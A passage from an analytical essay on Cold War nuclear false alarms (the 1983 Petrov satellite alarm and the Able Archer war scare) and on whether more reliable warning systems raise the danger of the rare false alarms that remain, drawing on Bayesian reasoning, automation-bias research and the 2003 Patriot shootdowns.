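General Lata went further than Podvig, saying that in September 1983 the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the system that controlled the nuclear forces. If he was right, their alarm could not have set off a launch by itself. But Podvig dates Oko's formal acceptance to nine months before the false alarm, and Forden and colleagues wrote that the Soviet Union had connected it to strategic command that year. Lata may have meant that commanders still treated the system as experimental after accepting it on paper, which would fit Petrov's distrust of it. He said this in correspondence more than 36 years after the event,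 and no published document settles the matter.

Someone above Petrov would probably have recognised the alarm as false, or at least waited for radar confirmation. His report made that easier than a confident report of an attack would have.

### How quickly leaders would have had to decide

Blair's view depends on Soviet leaders deciding before the radars could show whether missiles were coming. They would have had to act within roughly the first 15 minutes, relying on a new satellite system. If they had waited, the radars would have shown that there was no attack.

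The Soviet procedure, as Podvig reconstructs it, made this choice somewhat less pressured. The duty officer at the General Staff would have set up a secure conference call with the leadership, probably including Andropov, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Andropov almost certainly could not have ordered a launch alone. At most, the group needed to decide quickly whether to issue the preliminary command.

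The preliminary command would still have been a serious step. Podvig notes that leaders might issue it fairly readily because it was not a launch order. It would also have given a reserve command post authority to launch if the post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff. If American intelligence had noticed the change, Washington would have had its own ambiguous warning to interpret. Podvig concludes that the usual account somewhat exaggerates the danger. That is fair for a launch that night, but a Soviet alert set off by sunlight was a more realistic possibility.

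### Soviet launch policy in 1983

Podvig's strongest argument is that a Soviet launch order had to wait for nuclear explosions, so a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds could not have met that requirement. Around 1970, Soviet planners considered launch on warning but chose to ride out an attack and then retaliate. When they began to prepare for launch under attack in the early 1980s, they still required nuclear explosions before a launch order.

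Other experts have described the policy differently. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, wrote in an article published by the Carnegie Endowment that the Cold War had produced three types of nuclear strike, one of which was launch on warning. Podvig himself once held a similar view. In *The operational status of the Russian space-based early warning system*, Podvig (1994) called warning satellites "vital" to launch on warning, which he described as an important part of both countries' deterrence policies.

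Podvig's later view draws partly on conversations with Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet government's Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s. Khromov told him that some of the confusion came from terminology. Russian has one term for a strike launched before enemy warheads land and another for a strike launched after an attack. A third term combines the two, and English-speaking writers often translate it as "launch on warning". According to Khromov, leaders could order this combined strike only after the first explosions. But translation can't explain the whole disagreement, because Dvorkin described a decision based on early-warning data.

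The Soviet Union also had practical reasons to wait. Its planners wanted to be sure of destroying only a fairly small number of American targets, so they could accept heavy losses. Podvig cites a document that assumed only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that plans this way is under less pressure to fire before its missiles are hit.

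Podvig accepts that the command system technically permitted launch on warning. Once the leaders had issued the preliminary command, they could have ordered a launch without waiting for explosions. Under the plan, they were supposed to wait, but this depended on their choosing to follow it.

His account of the procedures is more convincing than Blair's because it describes each step and explains why Soviet leaders could be patient. Blair's point about fear is harder to dismiss, since fear could have weakened every safeguard at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a launch required leaders to believe the alarm, then decide before the radars reported, then ignore the plan to wait. If calm leaders had a 1 in 10 chance of taking each step once they reached it, the chance of a launch would be 1 in 1,000. If fear raised the chance of each step to 1 in 2, the chance of a launch would be 1 in 8.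 The disagreement about September 1983 is therefore partly about how frightened the Soviet leaders were.

### What tension did that night

Soviet forces had shot down Flight 007 less than four weeks earlier, and Petrov told the reporter quoted in the Sun Journal that relations with the United States "couldn't have been any worse". But he also thought that anyone who launched such an attack would have to be "completely crazy". Despite the tension, he did not interpret what he saw on his screens as an attack, and most of the reasons he gave for doubting the alarm had little to do with politics.

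| Petrov's reason | Would it have held in an acute crisis? |
|---|---|
| Five missiles were too few | Yes, unless he feared a small strike before a larger one |
| The satellite system was new and unreliable | Yes |
| The operators could not see a missile | Yes |
| An attack would have been crazy | Much less so |

Only the last of these depended on the political situation. Podvig thinks it mattered that Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war. September 1983 was tense, but the two sides were not fighting and neither had issued an ultimatum, so a sudden attack still seemed unlikely. An officer could not have reassured himself this way in October 1962.

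The alarm is often cited as the standard example of a technical fault that political tension made more dangerous. It offers only indirect evidence that tension had this effect, because the officer whose reasoning is best documented seems to have resisted it. If fear influenced anyone that night, it was probably someone above him, and hardly any available Soviet documents show what his superiors thought.

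Political rivalry may have contributed to the fault. According to Forden and colleagues, Petrov believed that the investigators tried to blame him to avoid admitting that flawed equipment had been rushed into service. The Soviet Union wanted the satellites because it feared a surprise attack, and that fear could have led officials to accept them too early. But Oko had been in development for about ten years, and Petrov had an interest in blaming the equipment.

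The Soviet military responded by watching the American missile fields from a second, very different angle. From 1984, it apparently kept one warning satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic for this purpose, so that sunlight that dazzled one satellite would be unlikely to dazzle the other. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out reflected sunlight.

The new satellite was not yet available in the autumn of 1983. If another false alarm had reached the General Staff that November, its officers would still have had the same unreliable system, which the September alarm had given them reason to distrust. They would also have been watching NATO rehearse for nuclear war.

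## The Able Archer exercise and the dispute over the 1983 war scare

Able Archer 83 was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff exchanged messages while hardly any troops moved. NATO held such an exercise every autumn to practise requesting, approving and sending orders to use nuclear weapons. Nothing malfunctioned during the November 1983 exercise, but Soviet air units in central Europe prepared for nuclear war while it was under way. Historians disagree about whether anyone in Moscow thought NATO might attack.

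### What NATO rehearsed

The exercise closed a months-long series called Autumn Forge. Jones (2013) pieced together its scenario from newly released American and NATO records in *Countdown to declassification*. In the scenario, Soviet-led forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and attacked West Germany. NATO could not hold them, and on the morning of 8 November it requested the use of a few nuclear weapons against fixed targets. The invasion continued, so NATO's commander requested a second round the next day, and NATO carried it out on 11 November.

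Sources date the exercise differently. Jones gives 7 to 11 November, while a British intelligence report of March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive, gives 2 to 11 November. In *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989), Leonard Perroots, an American general who was chief intelligence officer of US Air Forces in Europe at the time of the exercise, recalled that it started on the 3rd. The dates are consistent if preliminary messages, which the British report mentions, began on 2 or 3 November and the main exercise began on the 7th.

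The difference matters because Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany were already on alert by the evening of 2 November, days before NATO simulated any nuclear strikes. Their commanders can't have been reacting to those strikes, but they may have been reacting to a date they already knew. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reports that the Soviets expected the exercise between 3 and 11 November and began preparing in October.

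For the 1983 exercise, NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, according to the British report. In earlier years the imaginary forces had started at General Alert, the highest stage, but this time they climbed to it from normal readiness. Anyone listening would have heard NATO apparently mobilising and using unfamiliar message formats. Jones adds that commands moved to their alternative war headquarters, and that some participants mistakenly called B-52 flights nuclear "strikes". Before Able Archer began, 19,000 American soldiers had flown to Europe under radio silence as part of a related exercise.

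American officials knew that Soviet leaders were nervous. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles writes that the National Security Council kept President Reagan, the Vice President and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal.

### RYaN

RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet effort to detect Western preparations for a surprise strike. The name covered both a computer model and a spying campaign.

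The advisory board based its description of the model on secret sources. The model reportedly weighed 40,000 pieces of economic, political and military data and scored Soviet power on a scale where American power was 100. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, considered a score of 60 safe and 40 critical. In 1984 the model put the Soviet Union at 45. Such a score might show when an attack would be tempting, but it could not detect an attack.

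As part of the spying campaign, the KGB told its officers in London and other NATO capitals in February 1983 to watch for more direct signs. According to Jones, the tasks included checking supplies in blood banks and watching the heads of churches and banks. Miles also lists unusually full car parks at government buildings, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to evacuate their collections.

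Soviet intelligence officers in London had to report to Moscow every two weeks, even when they had found nothing. They didn't believe an attack was coming, but they sent alarming material because their superiors in Moscow wanted it. Two of them complained that their superiors were mistaken, and suspected that the London office was partly to blame.

A long enough list of indicators will produce warnings even when no attack is coming. Miles puts the number of signs on the final list at 292. Suppose a KGB station checks them all every fortnight, and each has a 2 per cent chance of appearing for some harmless reason. The station will find about six signs in an average fortnight, and will find none only about once in 14 years. Headquarters can learn little from six signs unless it knows how many appear in a normal fortnight. If it responds by ordering a wider search, the next report will contain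 more signs even though NATO has done nothing new.

An exercise can set off several indicators of an attack at once. The KGB's February instructions described NATO's nuclear consultations as a probable stage of immediate preparation for an attack, and Able Archer rehearsed those consultations. Such a sign is about as likely during an exercise as before a real attack, so by Bayes' rule it can't help anyone tell the two apart.

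Real events had already produced other possible signs of war preparations. After a truck bomb killed American marines in Beirut on 23 October, US bases tightened their security. The American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony, then caused a burst of coded messages between Washington and London. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that Moscow sent its stations urgent telegrams on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. He took them to imply that one possible explanation for the alert was a countdown to a nuclear strike. There was no such alert, but somebody may have noticed the tighter security after the Beirut bombing and mistaken it for one.

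### The case for real danger

The strongest evidence is what Soviet air units did. Perroots described an intercepted order to the fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany. Each regiment had to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If every regiment complied, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron asked permission to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts concluded that its crews were loading a real wartime set of weapons for the first time.

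Perroots read about the alert on the morning of 5 November and discussed it with General Billy Minter, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe. Minter asked whether they should raise the readiness of their own forces. Perroots advised him to wait because there wasn't enough evidence to justify raising it, although Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) says that commanders would ordinarily answer a Soviet alert with similar steps, if only to show that they had noticed.

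A month later Perroots saw another intelligence report. The commander of the Soviet air forces had also put the 4th Air Army in Poland on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote that he was "uncertain what advice I would have given" if he had known this in time. His restraint therefore depended partly on not knowing about the alert in Poland. The advisory board called his restraint "fortuitous, if ill-informed", as quoted in Nukewatch's *That Time an Airman Accidentally Prevented a Nuclear Apocalypse*.

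Perroots also didn't know that KGB analysts in Moscow, according to Gordievsky's later account, expected the West to attack from a stage of NATO readiness called State Orange. The imaginary forces in the exercise were at State Orange when Minter asked his question. If Minter had raised the readiness of his real aircraft, Soviet observers would have seen what looked like the exercise turning into the attack the analysts expected.

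The board reviewed hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried by Able Archer, and thought that at least some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It counted over 36 Soviet intelligence flights, significantly more than in earlier years, and reported that helicopters had carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. But it found the depth of Soviet concern "difficult to gauge".

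The board mainly criticized American intelligence, which had concluded in a 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the estimate, thought the Soviets were "just rattling their pots and pans". The board argued that analysts should have considered how much harm each possible mistake would do as well as how likely it was. Dismissing real fear as propaganda could lead to war, a much greater harm than would come from mistaking propaganda for real fear.

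Jones goes further than the board and argues that the Kremlin genuinely feared that full-scale war might be imminent. He points out that Soviet doctrine held that a large exercise could hide a pre-emptive attack. Soviet forces had themselves used exercises as cover before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. He also stresses the Pershing II, an American missile due in West Germany at the end of 1983, which he says could have reached Soviet command centres in ten minutes. According to the advisory board, it couldn't have reached Moscow from there, but the Warsaw Pact overestimated its range.

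### The case against

Miles looked at the files of the Soviet Union's allies, which are far more open than those in Moscow. He argues that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Staff at the KGB research institute developing it were still arguing about which signs to include. About a month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken".

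This is good evidence that nobody would have started a war because of a RYaN computer's output. It is weaker evidence that RYaN's spying campaign could do no harm, because officers abroad were already collecting warning signs and sending in reports. Alarming reports can influence readers at headquarters even if the software meant to analyse them is unfinished.

Miles also found that Warsaw Pact observers understood the exercise well. An East German military overview described its script, including the five days of limited nuclear use, and explained that NATO's rehearsal did not reflect its real view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak report covered Able Archer in little more than a page. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. (In a 2015 interview Rupp said that the Soviets had been "completely convinced"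 the exercise was cover for a real strike, so both sides can quote him.)

The East German overview was written before the exercise, and the Czechoslovak report dates from 1984. They show what the Soviet allies' analysts thought before and after the exercise, but they can't rule out a few days of alarm in between.

The Soviet leadership's behaviour is harder to reconcile with a war scare. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, held an emergency meeting after the loss of Flight 007 but none over Able Archer. Its next regular meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. Andropov was seriously ill and might have discussed the danger from his sickbed, but his security staff said no emergency visits took place. Mikhail Gorbachev, his protégé, said the exercise never came before the Politburo.

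Retired Soviet officers mostly said the same. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on nuclear doctrine, remembered "a period of great tension" but no war scare. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who was deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, accused Gordievsky of inventing the story to improve his standing in the West. But Jones quotes Akhromeev calling the Autumn Forge exercises "the most dangerous". Akhromeev may have worried about the exercises without believing that war was imminent.

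Miles stresses that the Warsaw Pact lifted the alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use, which would be a strange time to lift it if anyone feared a real strike. But the advisory board says only that the alert had evidently ended by 11 November, and the American intelligence report on the 4th Air Army dates it from 2 to 11 November. Perroots also remembered a photograph from about 9 November that showed fully armed Soviet fighters on air defence alert. If the alert lasted until 11 November, one of Miles's best arguments fails.

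Miles cites the historians Mark Kramer and Vojtech Mastny, who also doubted the war scare, based on Eastern sources. Kramer explains the telegrams of 8 or 9 November by saying that KGB informants passed on unfounded rumours and Gordievsky misread the result. No copy of the telegrams has turned up in the archives. However, Mastny noted that the East German security service shredded many files in 1989 and spared those that made its agents look competent or peace-loving. That may be why reports of calm, sensible analysis survived.

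Torigian (2021), reviewing Miles for the historians' network H-Diplo in *Article Review 1024*, largely endorsed him and warned against reconstructing Soviet thinking from American files. But he doubted that Able Archer was much of a test of nuclear stability, because Soviet observers saw a similar exercise every year and knew what to expect. He thought the September false alarm was arguably more revealing.

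### What each witness could have known

Miles argues that claims of a near-war depend on Gordievsky. That was a fair criticism in 2020, but the State Department published Perroots's memo the following year. Gordievsky knew nothing about the air force alert, and Perroots knew nothing about RYaN until Gordievsky's reports reached him in 1985, so their information came through separate channels. Together, their accounts are good evidence that parts of the Soviet system reacted unusually, though neither man could see why.

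| Source | Well placed to know | Badly placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Perroots | What Soviet air units did | Their reasons |
| Gordievsky | What Moscow asked KGB stations to look for | What the military had ordered |
| Advisory board, 1990 | Secret American and British reports | What was in Soviet and East German files |
| East German and Czechoslovak analysts | How their services understood the exercise | What Soviet commanders feared |
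| Politburo members | Whether the leadership discussed an attack | Possibly, how far the air force had gone |

Most of these accounts can be true together. Soviet air commanders probably took a serious precaution while the political leaders, who had not met to discuss an attack, did not expect one. A precaution doesn't require much fear, as the American bomber crews' response to the second alarm of June 1980 had shown. A Soviet general who thought there was a 1 per cent chance of attack might well have armed some aircraft, especially around the national holiday on 7 November, when an enemy might expect to catch people off guard.

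Recent releases have done more to confirm the alert than to explain it. In November 2025 the National Security Archive republished Perroots's memo because the State Department had quietly deleted it from its official history. In its reply to Perroots, the CIA called the alert "a worrisome episode" and warned that another officer in his place might have recommended a precautionary alert with "serious escalatory consequences". The Archive also posted a Soviet General Staff analysis from February 1984, whose author wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to distinguish from preparations for real aggression. He was writing for other officers, so he wasn't trying to frighten Western voters, but he was repeating his defence minister's line. In a study in the same collection, CIA analysts admitted that they didn't know how far the war scare reflected a real fear of imminent nuclear war.

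No published evidence shows that Soviet leaders considered striking first that week. But it is too early to call the week safe, because the relevant Soviet military and KGB records remain closed and the danger may have come from air units rather than the Politburo. November 1983 was certainly tense, but it probably wasn't an acute crisis, since nobody has shown that Soviet leaders thought war was close.

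Reagan took seriously the possibility that the Soviets were afraid. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to reassure them. Torigian thinks the episode may matter most because Reagan's belief in a war scare helped persuade him to seek a steadier relationship with Moscow.

### A false alarm during the exercise

If the satellites had again falsely reported five missiles on the night of 8 November, Soviet commanders would have received the alarm while NATO was rehearsing a nuclear release and some Soviet aircraft stood armed. This hypothetical assumes a different fault that produced the same display, because reflected sunlight is very unlikely to have caused the alarm so long after the equinox.

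Most of Petrov's reasons for disbelieving the alarm would still have applied during Able Archer, although the satellite picture would have helped only if the fault lay in the software. The exercise would even have been a reason to doubt the alarm, because NATO was rehearsing a war in Europe that had escalated over several days, and a handful of missiles from Montana didn't fit that scenario.

Soviet signals intelligence could have helped too. According to Miles, Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order. On an ordinary night, hearing no order would have been reassuring. But that week NATO was sending practice release messages in new formats, so they might have had to tell a practice order from a real one within minutes.

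Officers' idea of what an attack would look like could have mattered more than their general level of fear. With a prior of 1 in 100, and one real attack in a hundred looking like five missiles, the earlier calculation gave about a 5 per cent chance of attack after the alarm. If the September failure had persuaded officers that false alarms were twice as common, that figure would fall to about 2.5 per cent. But if the exercise had also convinced them that one attack in five would begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership, it would rise to about 34 per cent. They had some reason to worry about such a strike, though missiles that took half an hour to arrive were poorly suited to it.

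Political decisions would have been harder. The advisory board estimated that Soviet leaders would have no more than ten minutes to respond to a confirmed attack, and that at most three of them could authorise nuclear weapons. One was Andropov, who had been too ill to appear at the previous day's celebrations. Trying to reach him might have used up those minutes, but it might also have delayed any decision until the radars had shown that nothing was coming.

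A launch from the Soviet Union would still have been unlikely, particularly if Podvig is right that the plans required nuclear explosions first. A wider alert was more plausible. Commanders might have issued the preliminary command or moved more weapons to the aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Those aircraft were the weak point, because it isn't clear how much physical locks, rather than just orders, kept local commanders from using the weapons on them.

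Slow American intelligence might have helped at first. Perroots learned of the East German alert more than two days after it began, and of the Polish one only in December. A false alarm that the Soviets cancelled within ten minutes would probably have been over before any American commander knew about it. But Minter would have learned of a wider alert that lasted for days, and when he asked about raising the readiness of his own forces, it would have been much harder to advise him to wait.

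## Whether more reliable warning systems make rare false alarms more dangerous

The false alarm of September 1983 gave Soviet officers a reason to doubt the next one. Some writers think a false alarm could be more dangerous in a system that hardly ever fails, because its officers would have no such reason to doubt it. *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that the 1983 alarm could have led to nuclear war if an officer who simply trusted the system had been in Petrov's place. An article from the Stanley Center, an American policy institute, argues that an officer today might be much less willing to question the machine.

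### When the total risk rises

The argument has three premises:

1. A better warning system raises fewer false alarms.
2. Its operators therefore trust it more and get less practice at doubting it.
3. They are therefore more likely to act on any false alarm that still occurs.

Even if more reliable warning systems make each remaining false alarm more dangerous, the total danger may still fall. The expected number of mistaken actions is the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that someone acts on one. It rises only if the chance of acting grows by a larger factor than the number of false alarms falls. Suppose a new system produces a hundredth as many false alarms. If officers used to act on 1 false alarm in 1,000, they would now have to act on more than 1 in 10 for the expected number of mistaken actions to rise.

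The argument can apply to launch orders and other grave steps, but not to routine precautions that were already likely after a false alarm. If officers used to act on more than 1 false alarm in 100, a hundredfold cut in false alarms makes everyone safer even if they act on every one that is left. SAC's crews started their engines on both 3 June and 6 June 1980, so fewer false alarms would almost certainly have meant fewer engine starts. But nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile because of a false alarm. If the chance that a false alarm would lead to a launch was far below 1 in 100, it could have grown more than a hundredfold.

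### A mistaken prior

In the hypothetical crisis used earlier to explain Bayes' rule, the prior probability of attack was 1 in 1,000, the system gave a grave false alarm on one day in 500, and an alarm meant a 33 per cent chance of attack. If engineers cut the false alarms to one day in 50,000, the likelihood ratio rises to 0.99 ÷ 0.00002, or 49,500, and the same alarm means a 98 per cent chance of attack.

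That figure is correct only if the prior is correct. Suppose the true prior was 1 in 100,000, but frightened officers believed it was 1 in 1,000. After an alarm they would think an attack 98 per cent likely when the true figure was 33 per cent. With the old system and the same mistaken prior, they would have thought it 33 per cent likely when the true figure was about 0.5 per cent. That estimate would also have been badly wrong, but it would have left them plenty of doubt.

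The harm this causes depends on what people do at each level of belief. The table assumes a leader with the 90 per cent threshold described earlier, for whom acting on a false alarm is nine times as harmful as ignoring a real attack. It adds up the harm over a million crisis days like these, counting 1 for each real attack ignored and 9 for each false alarm acted on.

| Grave false alarms | Leader's estimate after an alarm | Response | Harm if the true prior is 1 in 1,000 | Harm if the true prior is 1 in 100,000 |
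|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day in 500 | 33 per cent | Waits | 1,000 | 10 |
| One day in 50,000 | 98 per cent | Acts | about 190 | about 180 |

If the leader's prior is right, the better system cuts the harm by about four-fifths. If his prior is a hundred times too high, the same improvement makes the harm 18 times greater, because he now acts on about 20 false alarms that he would have ignored under the old system. The new system is equally reliable in both cases. The added harm comes from his mistaken belief about the enemy, which he had not acted on before because the old system had such a poor record.

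He may also be wrong about how reliable the system is. One false alarm in 50,000 days is one in about 137 years, which is too rare to confirm by observation. Ten years without a grave false alarm would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one in 1,200 days. At that rate, an alarm in the same crisis would mean a 55 per cent chance of attack, not 98 per cent. Engineers can argue for a lower rate by testing the parts, but their tests cover only the failures they have thought of. Even those can be misjudged. The designers of the Soviet satellites thought they had avoided reflected sunlight, but it still caused a false alarm.

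### Petrov and a well-proven system

Petrov knew that his satellites were unreliable, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) mentions this alongside his best-known reason for doubting the alarm, that five missiles were too few. The two reasons depend on each other. The earlier calculation for five missiles gave only about a 0.5 per cent chance of attack if grave false alarms occurred on one day in 500. If they occurred on one day in 50,000, the chance would have been 33 per cent. A well-proven system would have removed most of the reassurance he got from the small number of missiles, and he would have had to rely more on the operators who couldn't see a missile.

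Petrov would plausibly have hesitated less if he had trusted the system more. But a system reliable enough to earn that trust would probably have filtered out the sunlight that set off the alarm, as Soviet engineers later made the real one do, so he would have had no alarm to assess.

The General Staff is a better example of the second premise, because a more reliable system would have given its officers less experience dismissing satellite alarms.

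### Experiments on trust in machines

Psychologists have studied the second premise since the early 1990s. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while a computer monitored the engines for faults. The computer's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between good and poor for others. Those whose computer had constant reliability missed far more of its failures. The difference disappeared when watching for faults was the volunteers' only task.

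Missing a fault that the computer also missed is an error of omission. A false alarm can lead to an error of commission, in which someone follows a wrong prompt. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both errors in another flight simulation. Volunteers without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the events they were watching for, but those whose aid failed to mention the events responded correctly to only 59 per cent. People with the aid also often followed its wrong advice, even though other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of such research that found more automation bias when an aid's accuracy was constantly high than when it varied.

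In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students alarms that were real 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. Most students responded to roughly the share of alarms that were real. If officers in the crisis example did the same, they would act on 33 per cent of alarms from the old system and 98 per cent from the new one. Their chance of acting on each alarm would triple, but false alarms would fall a hundredfold, so mistaken actions would fall by 97 per cent. Gradual adjustment of this kind can't raise the total risk with these numbers, although a sudden change at a threshold, like the imaginary leader's, can.

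People don't always learn to ignore a system that often gives false warnings. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined nearly 500 warnings of possible collisions from actual air traffic control operations. Almost half were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore true ones. The controllers could see the aircraft on their own radar displays, so they didn't have to rely on the warning alone.

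#### The lumberjack effect

Researchers sum up a related finding with a remark about felled trees: the higher they are, the farther they fall. Automation improves results while it works, and the more of a job it does, the worse people do when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend this conclusion, which comes from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. (DOA stands for "degree of automation".)

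The meta-analysis ranked the versions of a task in each experiment from least to most automated, then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation and how well people did. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to take over. The contrast was sharper, at +0.68 and −0.90, in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose an action, though only two of the six measured how well people did after a breakdown.

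The lumberjack effect concerns how much a machine does rather than how often it is right. It matters for warning systems mainly because people tend to give reliable machines more to do. It suggests that an officer can cope better with the failure of a computer that reports "five missiles" than with the failure of one that recommends a launch.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, which they think are different in kind from simple ones. Most of the volunteers in the meta-analysis were students doing unfamiliar tasks. Wickens and his co-authors reply, as their title indicates, that the critics' evidence did not properly test the effect. Neither side has tested the effect in a nuclear command post.

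#### Advice from AI

Newer experiments use advice from AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), volunteers reported their trust in an AI assistant as they worked with it. The more they trusted it, the more often they accepted wrong advice, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.78. When their trust was low, they rejected more of its good advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes if a correction took extra effort or if they already viewed AI favourably.

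The five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) resemble Petrov's problem more closely. People with access to AI advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", although the advice was usually wrong. They gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. Paying them for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance much less often than people without AI access. Petrov said he was never sure his alarm was false, and an officer who can remain unsure has a reason to wait for more evidence.

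Differences in participants' incentives and expertise may explain much of the disagreement between studies of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. All four that didn't find it used experts doing work like their own. The few studies that did find automation bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it.

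In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors asked 236 future officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify military targets, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task. The researchers credit military training and experience with AI but say they can't prove it. The experiment was also a survey, so no lives depended on the answers.

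Time pressure is the most obvious difference between a survey and a missile alarm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among pathologists, reports that earlier findings about time pressure conflict and that its effect may depend on the task.

The evidence is good for the second premise, that people check a trusted machine less. It is much weaker on whether their chance of acting on a false alarm grows faster than the number of alarms falls, because these experiments measured how often people made mistakes at a given level of reliability, not the total harm over years of use.

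### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar-guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each shot, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to an older system for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where most of the objects on its radar may be friendly aircraft.

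The Army was very pleased with how its Patriot missiles performed against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley warned the following year that the Army was trusting the Patriot's automatic mode too much, but the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. According to The Register (2004), British investigators also blamed a failure of the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly, and an inexperienced Patriot crew who relied heavily on technology. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British inquiry quoted in *Machine Failing*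 (2024).

Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired. In early April, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

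In about a month of war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriots engaged nine real ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns therefore amount to one mistake per 20,000 sorties, but nearly one in five of the system's engagements. (*Machine Failing* counts 12 engagements instead of 11, apparently by including an incident in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.)

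A mistaken assumption about how common enemy missiles would be helps explain how such a low error rate led to so many bad shots. The board wrote that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* likewise argues that automation would have made more sense if the coalition had faced such attacks. Very few missiles came, so any object the system classified as a missile was much more likely to be a friendly aircraft than the procedures assumed.

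Patriot is only a partial example of the danger of reliability, because it wasn't very reliable, and a more reliable system would probably have saved all three men. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many exercises. Testers had noticed that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but, according to *Machine Failing*, nobody fixed the fault or taught operators about it. The crews trusted the system because of the Army's confidence and their own training, not because it had a long record of correct warnings.

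The case supports the idea that skills fade when people don't use them. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had atrophied. But *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced crews probably could not have prevented the shootings with so little time and information, and puts more of the blame on how the Army and its contractors designed the software.

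### When greater reliability makes people safer

Decision theory offers one reply to the reliability argument. On average, free information can't make someone worse off by his own aims if he uses it correctly, because he could always ignore it. The reply holds when his prior and his estimate of the system's reliability are both about right, as in the table's first column of harms, where the better system cut the total from 1,000 to 190. It fails in the other column, and it would have failed for Patriot crews who had learned to overrate their system.

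Even the leader with the correct prior launches by mistake about 20 times in a million crisis days with the better system, whereas he never launched with the worse one. The better system still serves his own aims because it lets him respond to nearly all real attacks, but the country he hits by mistake would have been safer if he had kept the worse one.

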